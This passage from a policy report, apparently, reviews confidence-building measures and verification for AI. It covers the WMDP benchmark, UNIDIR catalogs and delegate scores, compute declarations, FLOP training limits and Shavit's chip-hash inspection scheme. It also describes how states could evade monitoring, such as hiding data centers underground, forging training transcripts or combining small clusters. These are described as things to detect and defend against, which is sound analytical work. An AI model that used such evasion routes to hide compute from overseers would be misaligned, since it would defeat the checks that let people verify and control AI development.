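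Even so, these correlations compare finished models. They don't show what a rival would gain from receiving a test, so they can't settle whether safety work can be shared. The hazardous-knowledge scores come from a public set of multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The same paper describes a method for removing such knowledge from a model, which lowered scores on these questions while mostly preserving the model's general abilities. Developers can therefore reduce dangerous knowledge separately, even though it normally grows with a model's other abilities.

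WMDP is close to what the 2023 catalog describes, so it makes a good test case. Questions about how to make a weapon would have required an answer key that was useful to attackers. WMDP's questions instead cover knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous knowledge, and they exclude anything sensitive or under export control.

The result is easy to share. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new coding model with several others, including Qwen3-Coder from the Chinese company Alibaba, which answered 83% of the biology questions correctly. The test didn't require Alibaba's cooperation because the questions and the model are both public. This is a modest form of verification, since outsiders can test a model's knowledge without relying on its developer's word. They can't do this with models that a company or an army keeps private.

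But removing the dangerous material makes the test less informative. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that it could guide someone through all the steps of making a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the chemistry questions, notes the same limitation.

Governments would learn more from tests of those steps, but such tests are much riskier to share. Li and colleagues wrote that developers' own evaluations were mostly private. Bucknall and colleagues warn that sharing these tests could leak sensitive information, and that a rival trying to build a dangerous capability could use them to measure its progress. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model during a test can also improve its performance in ordinary use. Robert Trager co-wrote both the Bucknall paper and the 2023 catalog.

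So the claim holds fairly well for work on refusals and tests based on public knowledge, but it is much weaker for evaluations of the most dangerous abilities.

### The section on observation and verification

"Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings" (2023) adapts its categories from UNODA's repository. It keeps communication, cooperation and verification, and adds transparency. It drops training and education as a heading, though it mentions that table-top exercises could go under it. It also drops military constraints, UNODA's category for limits, without giving a reason.

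The catalog still has a verification section, but none of the seven measures appears in it. The section is only two paragraphs long. The first cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The paragraph also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a mistake because that treaty has no verification system, as Horowitz had noted in 2021.

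According to the catalog, efforts to detect AI misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. Its only example is American export controls on chips and chipmaking materials, aimed mostly at Russia and China. The catalog acknowledges that export controls aren't necessarily confidence-building measures. This understates the difference, because the controls keep technology from a rival and don't verify anything the rival has declared.

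They then explain why hardware controls are unlikely to prevent misuse:

1. Algorithms keep improving, so developers can do more with the same chips.
2. Users can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further for a new purpose.
3. Anyone can use a powerful model over the internet without owning the chips it runs on.
4. Open-source models offer an alternative to the ones that companies control.

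Denying a state technology also does nothing about how it uses what it already has.

These are good reasons to doubt that withholding chips will stop misuse, but they are less relevant to the measures missing from the catalog. The first counts against a fixed training limit, because a ceiling on computing power would allow more capable models every year. The second also counts against it to some extent. The other two concern people who use finished models, so they don't show that a limit on the largest training runs would fail. None of the four is a reason for states to avoid declaring their data centers or letting others check them. Other researchers published ideas for monitoring large training runs that same year.

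The conclusion comes closer to a proposal. Two of the workshop's groups independently suggested an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The authors called the analogy potentially problematic. Participants also suggested rewards for states that accept monitoring, starting with access to shared testing facilities and later including data and subsidies. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, already have plenty of data, so they might not be tempted. Nobody specified what the monitors would look at.

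The authors added that some countries may expect CBMs to put them at a disadvantage, which could make more intrusive monitoring and verification "politically intractable in the near-term". They were judging what governments would accept in 2023, not whether monitoring is technically possible or worthwhile.

On the four-point scale, verification therefore scores "discussed but not proposed", while compute declarations and training limits are absent. According to the catalog, states are unlikely to limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. Verification is the usual way to provide that guarantee, so a catalog that treats verification as out of reach has little basis for proposing limits.

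## The UN research institute's 2024 catalog and how states scored it

The 2023 catalog showed little about what governments would accept. In May 2024, UNIDIR invited delegates from member states to a closed workshop and asked them to score a list of possible measures. Ioana Puscas, the institute's researcher on AI, published the list and the scores that July.

Puscas made ten suggestions. Two could contain limits, but only on how states use AI. None mentions computing power or the training of models. On average, the delegates found the two possible limits slightly less acceptable than the other options but slightly more likely to have an impact. They liked the option of a new UN expert group least.

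### Ten suggestions and sixteen options

In her 2022 framing paper, Puscas planned to study only military AI and called a blanket ban on AI technologies unfeasible. By 2024 she had widened the scope to AI and international security, including civilian uses. The framing paper left open whether the measures would cover AI development and testing, particular uses, or conduct in war. A measure on training would therefore have fit the project.

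She started from risks that an earlier phase of the project had sorted into two groups. The first covers problems with the technology itself (safety, cybersecurity and the way people work with AI systems). The second covers miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Like the OpenAI and Berkeley catalog, this list has no heading for a race to build more powerful models or for losing control of one.

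Six of the ten suggestions come with two options for carrying them out, which makes sixteen options in all. Delegates scored each option from 1 (none) to 4 (high) on "acceptability", meaning political acceptance and feasibility, and on "impact", meaning the expected positive effect.

| Suggestion | Option | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies | Commit publicly to writing one | 3.7 | 3.3 |
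| | Share good practice on writing them | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Common safety standards | Exchanges between national experts | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| | A new international mechanism for safety issues | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons | Publish how the reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| | Fund training for reviewers | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Talks between militaries | Discuss scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
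| | Discuss uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Civilian research on safety and cybersecurity | Support it at home | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| | Promote Track II exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Measures for particular applications or domains | Agree on principles for high-risk areas | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Autonomous weapons | Adopt a code of conduct | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Testing and evaluation | Publish good practice | 3.5 | 3.2 |
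| Preventing proliferation and misuse | Strengthen national controls | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| | Convene experts and raise awareness internationally | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| A UN process | Set up a group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas offered the list for states to consider, partly so that they could find out how much cooperation they were comfortable with. All ten suggestions score "proposed in general terms" on the four-point scale. The talks between militaries come closest to having a procedure, because she suggested holding them every year and passing the results on within each government, though the yearly interval is only an example.

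Several familiar measures are missing from the list or barely present. It has no hotline or provenance measure. It mentions incident reporting and red-teaming only as examples, mainly of topics that scientists might discuss in Track II exchanges.

### The two suggestions that could contain limits

The suggestion on particular applications or domains was for states to identify areas of high or unacceptable risk and agree on how to handle them, perhaps in a joint declaration. Puscas wrote that this could include not using AI in some contexts and strictly limiting its use in others. The code of conduct for autonomous weapons could define "rules of the road", set red lines for deploying them, and describe ways to avoid accidental escalation.

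Both count as constraints under the wording rule, but Puscas let states decide what to restrict. Horowitz and Scharre had named specific limits in 2021, such as a ban on nuclear-armed drones. Puscas's description would cover a declaration that kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but also one that ruled out only something no military wanted to do.

The catalog's ten suggestions include no compute declarations or training limits, so a state could adopt all of them and still train a model of any size without telling anyone what chips it had. Verification barely qualifies as "discussed but not proposed". The UN checklist that Puscas reproduced includes confirming that a state has carried out a measure, but she didn't say how to do that for her own suggestions.

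Her own table of existing measures included a precedent for compute declarations. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states fill in forms that declare their research centers, laboratories and vaccine factories. A government could list its data centers in much the same way.

But the biological forms haven't worked very well. UNIDIR's experts described submissions as scant and inconsistent, mostly because states are unwilling to take part, though some also lack trained staff. A state may report no major changes even when its biotech industry has advanced greatly. Other states make honest mistakes because they are short of time or their agencies don't coordinate. Without a verification system, other governments may struggle to tell a mistake from a lie. Declarations of chips and data centers could easily have the same problem if nobody checked them.

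### Who scored the options

The scores come from a single workshop. The delegates represented all of the UN's regional groups, but Puscas didn't name their countries or say how many responded. Readers therefore can't tell whether the United States or China took part, which matters because the measures are meant to reduce mistrust between rivals. The charts show the spread of votes as a shaded area, without counts. Puscas cautioned that the results were illustrative and that a larger group might have scored the options differently.

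The two scales may also overlap, because a delegate who thinks a measure will never happen may well give it a low score for impact too. One view at the workshop was that most of the measures were desirable in theory, and that the scores reflected what seemed feasible and useful at the time.

The full suggestion on high-risk areas includes refraining from some uses of AI, but its label on the chart mentions only identifying risks and agreeing on principles and approaches. If the delegates scored the shorter version, some may not have been thinking about limits at all.

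### Did delegates prefer measures that matter less?

Perhaps catalogs contain the measures governments will accept rather than those that would matter most. Some of the scores fit this idea. Committing to a national strategy was the most acceptable option, at 3.7, but scored only 3.3 for impact. Sharing good practice in testing scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. The possible limits scored higher for impact than for acceptability. Principles for high-risk areas scored 3.2 for acceptability and 3.6 for impact, the highest impact score of all, and the code of conduct scored 3.0 and 3.2.

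These differences are small. If ten delegates voted, two of them could have closed the gap for the code of conduct by each raising its acceptability score by one point, and four could have closed the gap for high-risk areas in the same way. Both options also scored at least 3 for acceptability, on a scale where 3 meant "moderate".

A catalog of only the five most acceptable options would contain Track II exchanges, good practice in testing, international work on proliferation, and the two options on national strategies. It would leave out the principles for high-risk areas. Its five options would average 3.26 for impact in the delegates' scores, while the five with the highest impact scores average 3.46. Choosing by acceptability rather than impact would therefore change most of the list but lower the average impact score by only a fifth of a point.

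The full set of scores doesn't show a trade-off between acceptability and impact either, which would appear as a negative correlation. Across the sixteen options the correlation is about 0.5, mostly because the expert group option scored lowest on both scales. Without it, the correlation is about 0.1, so acceptability and impact were almost unrelated among the other fifteen.

The survey therefore supports the idea only weakly. It also can't show what delegates thought of compute declarations or training limits, because neither was on the list. If these measures were left off because of concerns about acceptability, that happened before the delegates saw the list.

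### Puscas's explanation of the scores

Puscas attributed many of the scores to how much each option would require of a government. A national strategy is politically easy to adopt, and the suggestion applies only to states that don't have one yet, but a strategy may also do less to reassure other countries. She thought principles for high-risk areas probably lost a little support because they imply a politically binding document. Talks between militaries also deal with high-risk uses but require only dialogue, and both options for such talks scored well on both scales.

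The two least acceptable options were the expert group, at 2.5, and a new international mechanism for AI safety, at 2.8. Neither limits anything, so reluctance to accept limits can't explain all the low scores. Puscas suggested that states worried about duplicating existing talks and that small delegations lacked the staff for more meetings. Some participants wanted to avoid "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". A few respondents still gave the new safety mechanism high scores.

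The code of conduct's score is harder to interpret. States have argued for years in a UN group on lethal autonomous weapons about whether to negotiate a treaty, and several insist that CBMs must not replace one. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty couldn't adequately reduce the risks and that states would need CBMs even if they agreed on one. Puscas thought some states might believe that promoting a code would weaken their case for a treaty. If so, part of the code's fairly low score came from governments that want stricter limits, and the average doesn't show how much came from them and how much from governments that want no limits.

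The scores on legal reviews may be more relevant to compute. Delegates preferred funding training for reviewers (3.3) to publishing how their own reviews work (3.0). Puscas read this as a sign that states are more willing to build expertise than to share information about their own processes. The difference is again small, but states might be more reluctant to list their AI chips, since that would reveal considerably more than the steps in a legal review.

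Puscas was writing mainly for multilateral processes, where she says constraints have been rarer. That may help explain why only two of her suggestions leave room for limits. But the delegates didn't object to constraints as a category. One comment at the workshop was that her division between measures to take and measures to avoid could be useful for AI. Another was that global norms are needed because malicious actors could otherwise move to countries without constraints.

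### UNIDIR's proposals in 2025 and 2026

UNIDIR's later proposals are more specific about incidents and notification, but they don't take up compute or training. In July 2025, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, published a ten-step road map. Puscas was one of the co-authors. Their menu of CBMs has four items:

- voluntary exchanges of information;
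- notification of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI, so that other states don't misinterpret them;
- joint groups of technical experts from different militaries, who would share good practice on safety;
- a mechanism for states to report incidents and near misses involving AI systems.

Incident reporting, which was only an example in 2024, became a separate item in the road map. The notification item was new and resembles the classic European measures for troop exercises. But the road map has no notice periods or reporting forms, so all four items still score "proposed in general terms".

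Persi Paoli and colleagues moved the possible limits out of the list of CBMs. They discussed a code of conduct separately, as a form that voluntary norms might take, and added that states could still negotiate binding restrictions on particular uses. Their road map is narrower than the 2024 catalog because they returned to military AI.

Their first recommendation was a new UN process on military AI, even though a new UN expert group had come last in the 2024 survey. The General Assembly took a step in that direction in 2025, when it agreed to hold informal exchanges the following year, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. These took place in Geneva in June 2026, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The Centre sees a chance of a more permanent forum but expects difficulty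 because the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together. Three days of informal talks commit states to much less than an expert group does, but the scores from one workshop were still probably not a reliable guide to what states would agree to later.

UNIDIR has kept consulting governments. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarized five regional consultations from 2025. Participants worried about armed groups obtaining AI and about escalation involving nuclear powers. They wanted practical tools for applying principles of responsible military AI, closer work with industry, and neutral channels for building trust. At an international summit on military AI in February 2026, UNIDIR (2026) also discussed good practice on CBMs with a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The center takes part in a Track II dialogue with American experts.

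That year, Puscas briefed the UN secretary-general's advisory board on disarmament about transparency and cooperation measures for military AI. The board's members include experts from the United States, China and Russia. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the board thought a toolbox of CBMs for military AI could include information sharing, common testing standards, structured dialogues, and help for states with less technical capacity. The toolbox includes no limits on military AI. The board expects CBMs for emerging technologies to remain incremental and non-binding in the near term, but it won't make its final recommendations until June 2027.

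UNIDIR works on verification for other weapons. Its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) describes "demonstrative verification", which includes protocols for producing credible information about compliance even when a treaty lacks extensive provisions for checking it. The institute also planned projects on verifying the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The AI projects in the same report are mostly about responsible military use and how companies should behave when they develop AI for armed forces.

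## Compute declarations and training limits in verification research

Researchers were already proposing compute declarations and training limits when the OpenAI and Berkeley catalog came out in August 2023. Most wrote about treaties and how to verify them rather than confidence-building. But in March 2023, one suggested that competitors could report their large training runs to each other, and called this a confidence-building measure.

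Proposals have since become very specific. A 2025 draft treaty would require governments to register, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 top AI chips. Methods for checking such a register are less developed. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start fairly soon, but nobody has yet built or tested many of the devices that would show what a chip has computed. No published method reliably finds a hidden data center with fewer than about 10,000 top chips.

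### Four proposals from 2023

The March suggestion came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The paper, whose title refers to a language model, describes how a government could catch someone who secretly trains a large model in breach of agreed rules. The rules might require developers to report large training runs, get approval for them or avoid them altogether. Shavit's system covers only specialized data-center chips, because policing personal computers would be unacceptable.

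A month later, Baker (2023) asked in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* whether nuclear inspections offered a precedent. Baker concluded that the foreseeable problems could become no worse than those states had managed with nuclear weapons, but only after much preparation. Researchers would have to find affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to start with a limited system they could expand quickly. Baker also expected states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a lower priority.

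Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published on 29 August 2023. It would certify whole countries, not companies or projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. Other countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. Trager was therefore working on much stronger oversight in the same month that Shoker and colleagues published the workshop catalog, which he co-wrote. Miles Brundage, another co-author of the catalog, later co-wrote two of the main reports on verification.

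Some Chinese scientists supported monitoring too. In October 2023, Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened a meeting at Ditchley Park in England with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In a joint statement, the scientists asked governments to monitor large data centers and track AI incidents. They also called for mandatory registration and independent audits of advanced models, according to AGORA's policy database entry *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)*. A government that monitored its own data centers would have the information needed for a compute declaration, but it might not want to share that information with a rival.

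### Counting chips and declaring data centers

Later proposals mostly combine the same steps: governments count the chips, declare where they are, report large training runs and let others check. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a particularly detailed example. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced it, want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban the largest training runs and some AI research.

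Counting new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data center.

This would miss chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. China also has its own growing chip industry, which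 foreign inspectors could monitor only with its consent.

Under the draft, each government then registers the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the threshold, with serial numbers where available and details of how the chips are connected. It updates the register every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The Vienna Document's yearly exchange of information works in much the same way. If the draft were one of the catalogs in this comparison, its compute declaration would easily score "proposed with a procedure".

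A register makes checking easier because an undeclared cluster is itself a violation, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove that anyone trained a forbidden model there. But the register can't reveal a cluster that a government has left out.

Declarations and inspections are standard in this literature. Of the eight works that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors. The comparison covers only works with detailed measures for verification or enforcement, and Aaron Scher was the lead author of two of the eight, so the count is weak evidence of how popular the ideas are more widely.

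### Reporting and limiting training runs

Under the draft, a government must report any training run of more than 10²² FLOP before it starts. The report includes the training code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

That ceiling is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Other proposals are more permissive. Four of the eight works in *How to Catch a GPU* set a ceiling on total training compute: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Researchers who want a limit therefore disagree by a factor of a thousand on where to set it.

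Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They chose FLOP because they are fairly easy to define and count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the underlying problem: nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

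A FLOP limit gives inspectors something physical to measure, but, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges, it measures the computation used in training rather than what the resulting model can do. Even if inspectors can prove that a run stayed below the limit, someone still has to show that the limit is safe. A limit on large runs also does not address harmful small models or copies of existing dangerous models.

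### Checking what the chips computed

Reports of training runs need checking because a developer could understate a run or leave it out. Shavit's method uses records from the chips themselves. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The check would work like this:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the weights it is holding.
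2. The software calculates a hash of the copy, which is a short code that in practice matches only that copy. It stores the hash where the developer can't change it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. An inspector picks chips at random, reads their hashes and asks for the matching transcripts.
5. The inspector and the developer check that training according to the transcript would really have produced those weights. If so, the transcript shows how large the run was and what data went into it.

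The inspector doesn't need to examine every chip, because one chip with evidence of a forbidden run is enough. In the simplest case, the required number of chips is

*s* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

where *p* is the desired chance of catching the run and *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it.

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and completes a forbidden training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. The run needs about 3,800 of the chips working at full speed. If each chip records its weights once every ten days on average, about 95% of them will hold a record of the run. So *q*, the share of all the developer's chips that hold such a record, is about 3.6%. An inspector who examines slightly more than 60 chips a month, or about 770 a year, has a 90% chance of catching the run.

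Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Shavit's figure falls to 60 chip inspections a year for a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP, and rises to 24,300, almost a quarter of the developer's chips, for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. The IAEA had about 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI already counts twice as many chips, so if each were that fast, monitoring them would take roughly twice as many inspectors, which is still a small number for an international agency.

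The bigger difficulty is getting trustworthy records. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features, and a government with unlimited access to a chip could tamper with it, so Shavit also wanted inspectors to look for physical damage. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way.

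In the last step, inspectors would check the transcript by repeating only parts of the training run, because repeating all of it would be very expensive. A dishonest developer might invent a transcript that passes, so this step depends on tests for such fakes, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues still listed as an unsolved challenge in 2025.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher and Lisa Thiergart first published in November 2024, notes that many ideal verification methods aren't yet feasible but that physical inspections of data centers can often replace them. The 2025 draft follows this approach by initially giving inspectors continuous access to the chips, along with tamper-proof cameras and power readings.

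Another option is to require slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow cables would let people use existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Strict checks could therefore begin without new chips, but developers would have to accept foreign inspectors in their data centers at all times.

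### Why register a cluster of sixteen chips?

Sixteen H100s on their own would take about 500 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and might average 40% of that during training. Together they would perform 16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

The table compares them with a large cluster running at the same 40%:

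| Size of run | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (the draft requires a report) | 18 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (the draft's limit for further training of existing models) | 6 months | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit for new models) | 5 years | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 years | 9½ months |

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a faster, less precise number format and run at an average of 50% of their peak speed. Under these assumptions, the chips are about two and a half times as fast, so sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

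The draft sets its registration threshold so low mainly because its training limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low. An unregistered cluster of sixteen chips would need years to exceed that limit, but one of 100 chips could do it in less than ten months. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a cluster of 16,000 chips would take as long to reach it as sixteen chips take to reach the current one.

Developers might also combine small clusters. Five hundred clusters of sixteen chips could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, if someone found an efficient way to train one model across all of them. The draft therefore forbids owners from networking unregistered chips into larger clusters and restricts research on training methods that work across many sites.

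Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in two years.

The registration threshold is no lower than 16 H100s for practical reasons. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to register anything. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips are hard to find, and a lower threshold would be even harder to enforce.

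### Which methods are ready

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A government can use five of them on its own:

- satellite and other remote images;
- whistleblowers;
- energy monitoring;
- customs data;
- financial intelligence.

Three methods need the suspected country's permission, because inspectors must visit its data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reports from chips, need chipmakers' help. States have used the methods in the first group for decades to check other agreements. The two chip-based methods may need more research, and nobody knows how well they would work in practice.

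Baker, Kulp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later. They looked at rules for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and described six "layers" of verification. Each layer could in principle detect violations without the others:

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record traces of each chip's activity | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
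| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Use power and other readings to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Could fit existing chips, but with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Help staff report violations | Ready to implement |
| Interviews | Question staff about what they work on | Simple, with precedents |
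| National intelligence | Gather information through spies and intercepted signals | In use for other agreements |

The layers that are ready all depend on people, and the authors say it is unclear how effective they would be. A whistleblower program works only if someone in a secret project is willing and able to speak. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government might keep its staff from contacting anyone, and they suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution. The technical layers could provide stronger evidence, but developers could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

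Also in July 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the report *Verification for International AI Governance*. Trager and Brundage were co-authors. *How to Catch a GPU* lists chip registries, factory inspections and cryptographic proofs of training among the report's measures.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from CNAS, the think tank behind the 2021 catalog, that ideal secure chips would take two to five years to develop and less secure versions only months. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and still thought two to five years was the best estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, and that AI is advancing too fast to allow that much time.

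Export controls may offer a chance to practice using verification tools that could later help monitor an international agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing.

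### Hidden chips

The most serious technical objection is that a government could declare most of its data centers and hide one. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the best clue in a satellite image is the cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100s usually has large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-meter container with no distinctive appearance. One image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

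These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest ways to hide it, such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or placing the data center inside a power plant. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. As the table above shows, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a year.

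The nuclear record is only partly reassuring. Baker found no known major failures by the strongest verification systems. But earlier IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites. In every case, the secret program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. An AI project might leave less time, because a large hidden cluster could break the draft's training limit in days.

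Other evidence would help inspectors find hidden chips. A large data center needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might disclose it, and sales records can show who bought the chips. If inspectors track all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones mainly when the agreement begins. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* describes finding hidden chips as the part of verification most likely to fail as the thresholds drop.

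### Secrecy

Governments and companies may refuse inspections because they fear spying. Baker replies that states accepted similar risks with nuclear technology. Nearly all disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Shavit's method would limit what inspectors see. The developer could remove any sensitive storage before sending chips to a neutral site, and hand over hashes instead of the data. The draft lets inspectors view code and data under supervision but forbids them to take storage devices away. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although the authors admit that other members might find this unfair.

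These replies are more convincing for a declaration than for a check on training. A list of data centers reveals less than the location of a missile base, and rivals probably know about the largest sites already. But under the draft, American developers would have to show Chinese inspectors the code for every training run above 10²² FLOP, and Chinese developers would have to do the same for American inspectors. The closest nuclear precedent is probably the 1991 START treaty, under which each side gave the other nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights.

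### More efficient algorithms

Verification researchers accept the 2023 workshop's point that better algorithms weaken controls on hardware. Governments could keep lowering a training limit to compensate, but the limit would eventually apply to clusters too small to find.

Shavit answered that the most advanced models, which give society the least time to adapt, will probably still need large numbers of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues likewise argued in 2025 that frontier AI remained an industrial undertaking despite more efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1. This is a reasonable defense of declarations and reporting, since both can follow the frontier as it moves. It is a much weaker defense of a ban, because a dangerous level of ability stays dangerous after it becomes cheap to reach.

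Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check compliance but doesn't settle which research should be illegal. Ordinary computer science research could easily be close to what is banned, and a researcher's ideas are much harder to inspect than a data center.

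Training limits also rest on the assumption that the danger comes from new models. Scher and colleagues warn that if an existing model can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to monitor how people use it, which would be more invasive. The 2026 calls for pacing respond to a similar concern about automated research.

### Declarations as a first stage

The draft goes well beyond a voluntary measure, since it allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop a country from building superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also treats such limits as arms control and calls START perhaps the closest precedent.

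Yet Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that begins with confidence-building. The United States and China would first track chips at home and make limited declarations about them. In the second stage, they would:

- open secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials;
- exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers;
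- notify each other before training runs or deployments above agreed thresholds.

The ban on large training runs would take effect only in the fourth stage. The paper presents this sequence as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, but it puts emergency communication and compute declarations in the same package. Of the two, the 2023 catalog included only emergency communication.

It is less clear how much the early declarations would reassure anyone. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration of chips can't provide enough assurance for their treaty, because each side would assume that the other was hiding some. Baker's history gives a reason to start anyway, since every one of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one, and the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. An unverified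 list of data centers might do little to reduce mistrust in its first year, but it would give later inspectors something to check.

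## Catalogs for US–China talks in 2025 and 2026, and what the two governments agreed

Scher and colleagues sketched a path to a treaty in which the United States and China open secure channels and tell each other about their data centers in the same stage. In September 2026, the two governments agreed only on communication. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for AI incidents, but did not agree to declare chips, limit training or check either.

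Experts had written several catalogs of measures for such talks. None of the five compared below lists a compute declaration or a training limit, though two discuss other limits and one suggests joint research on verification.

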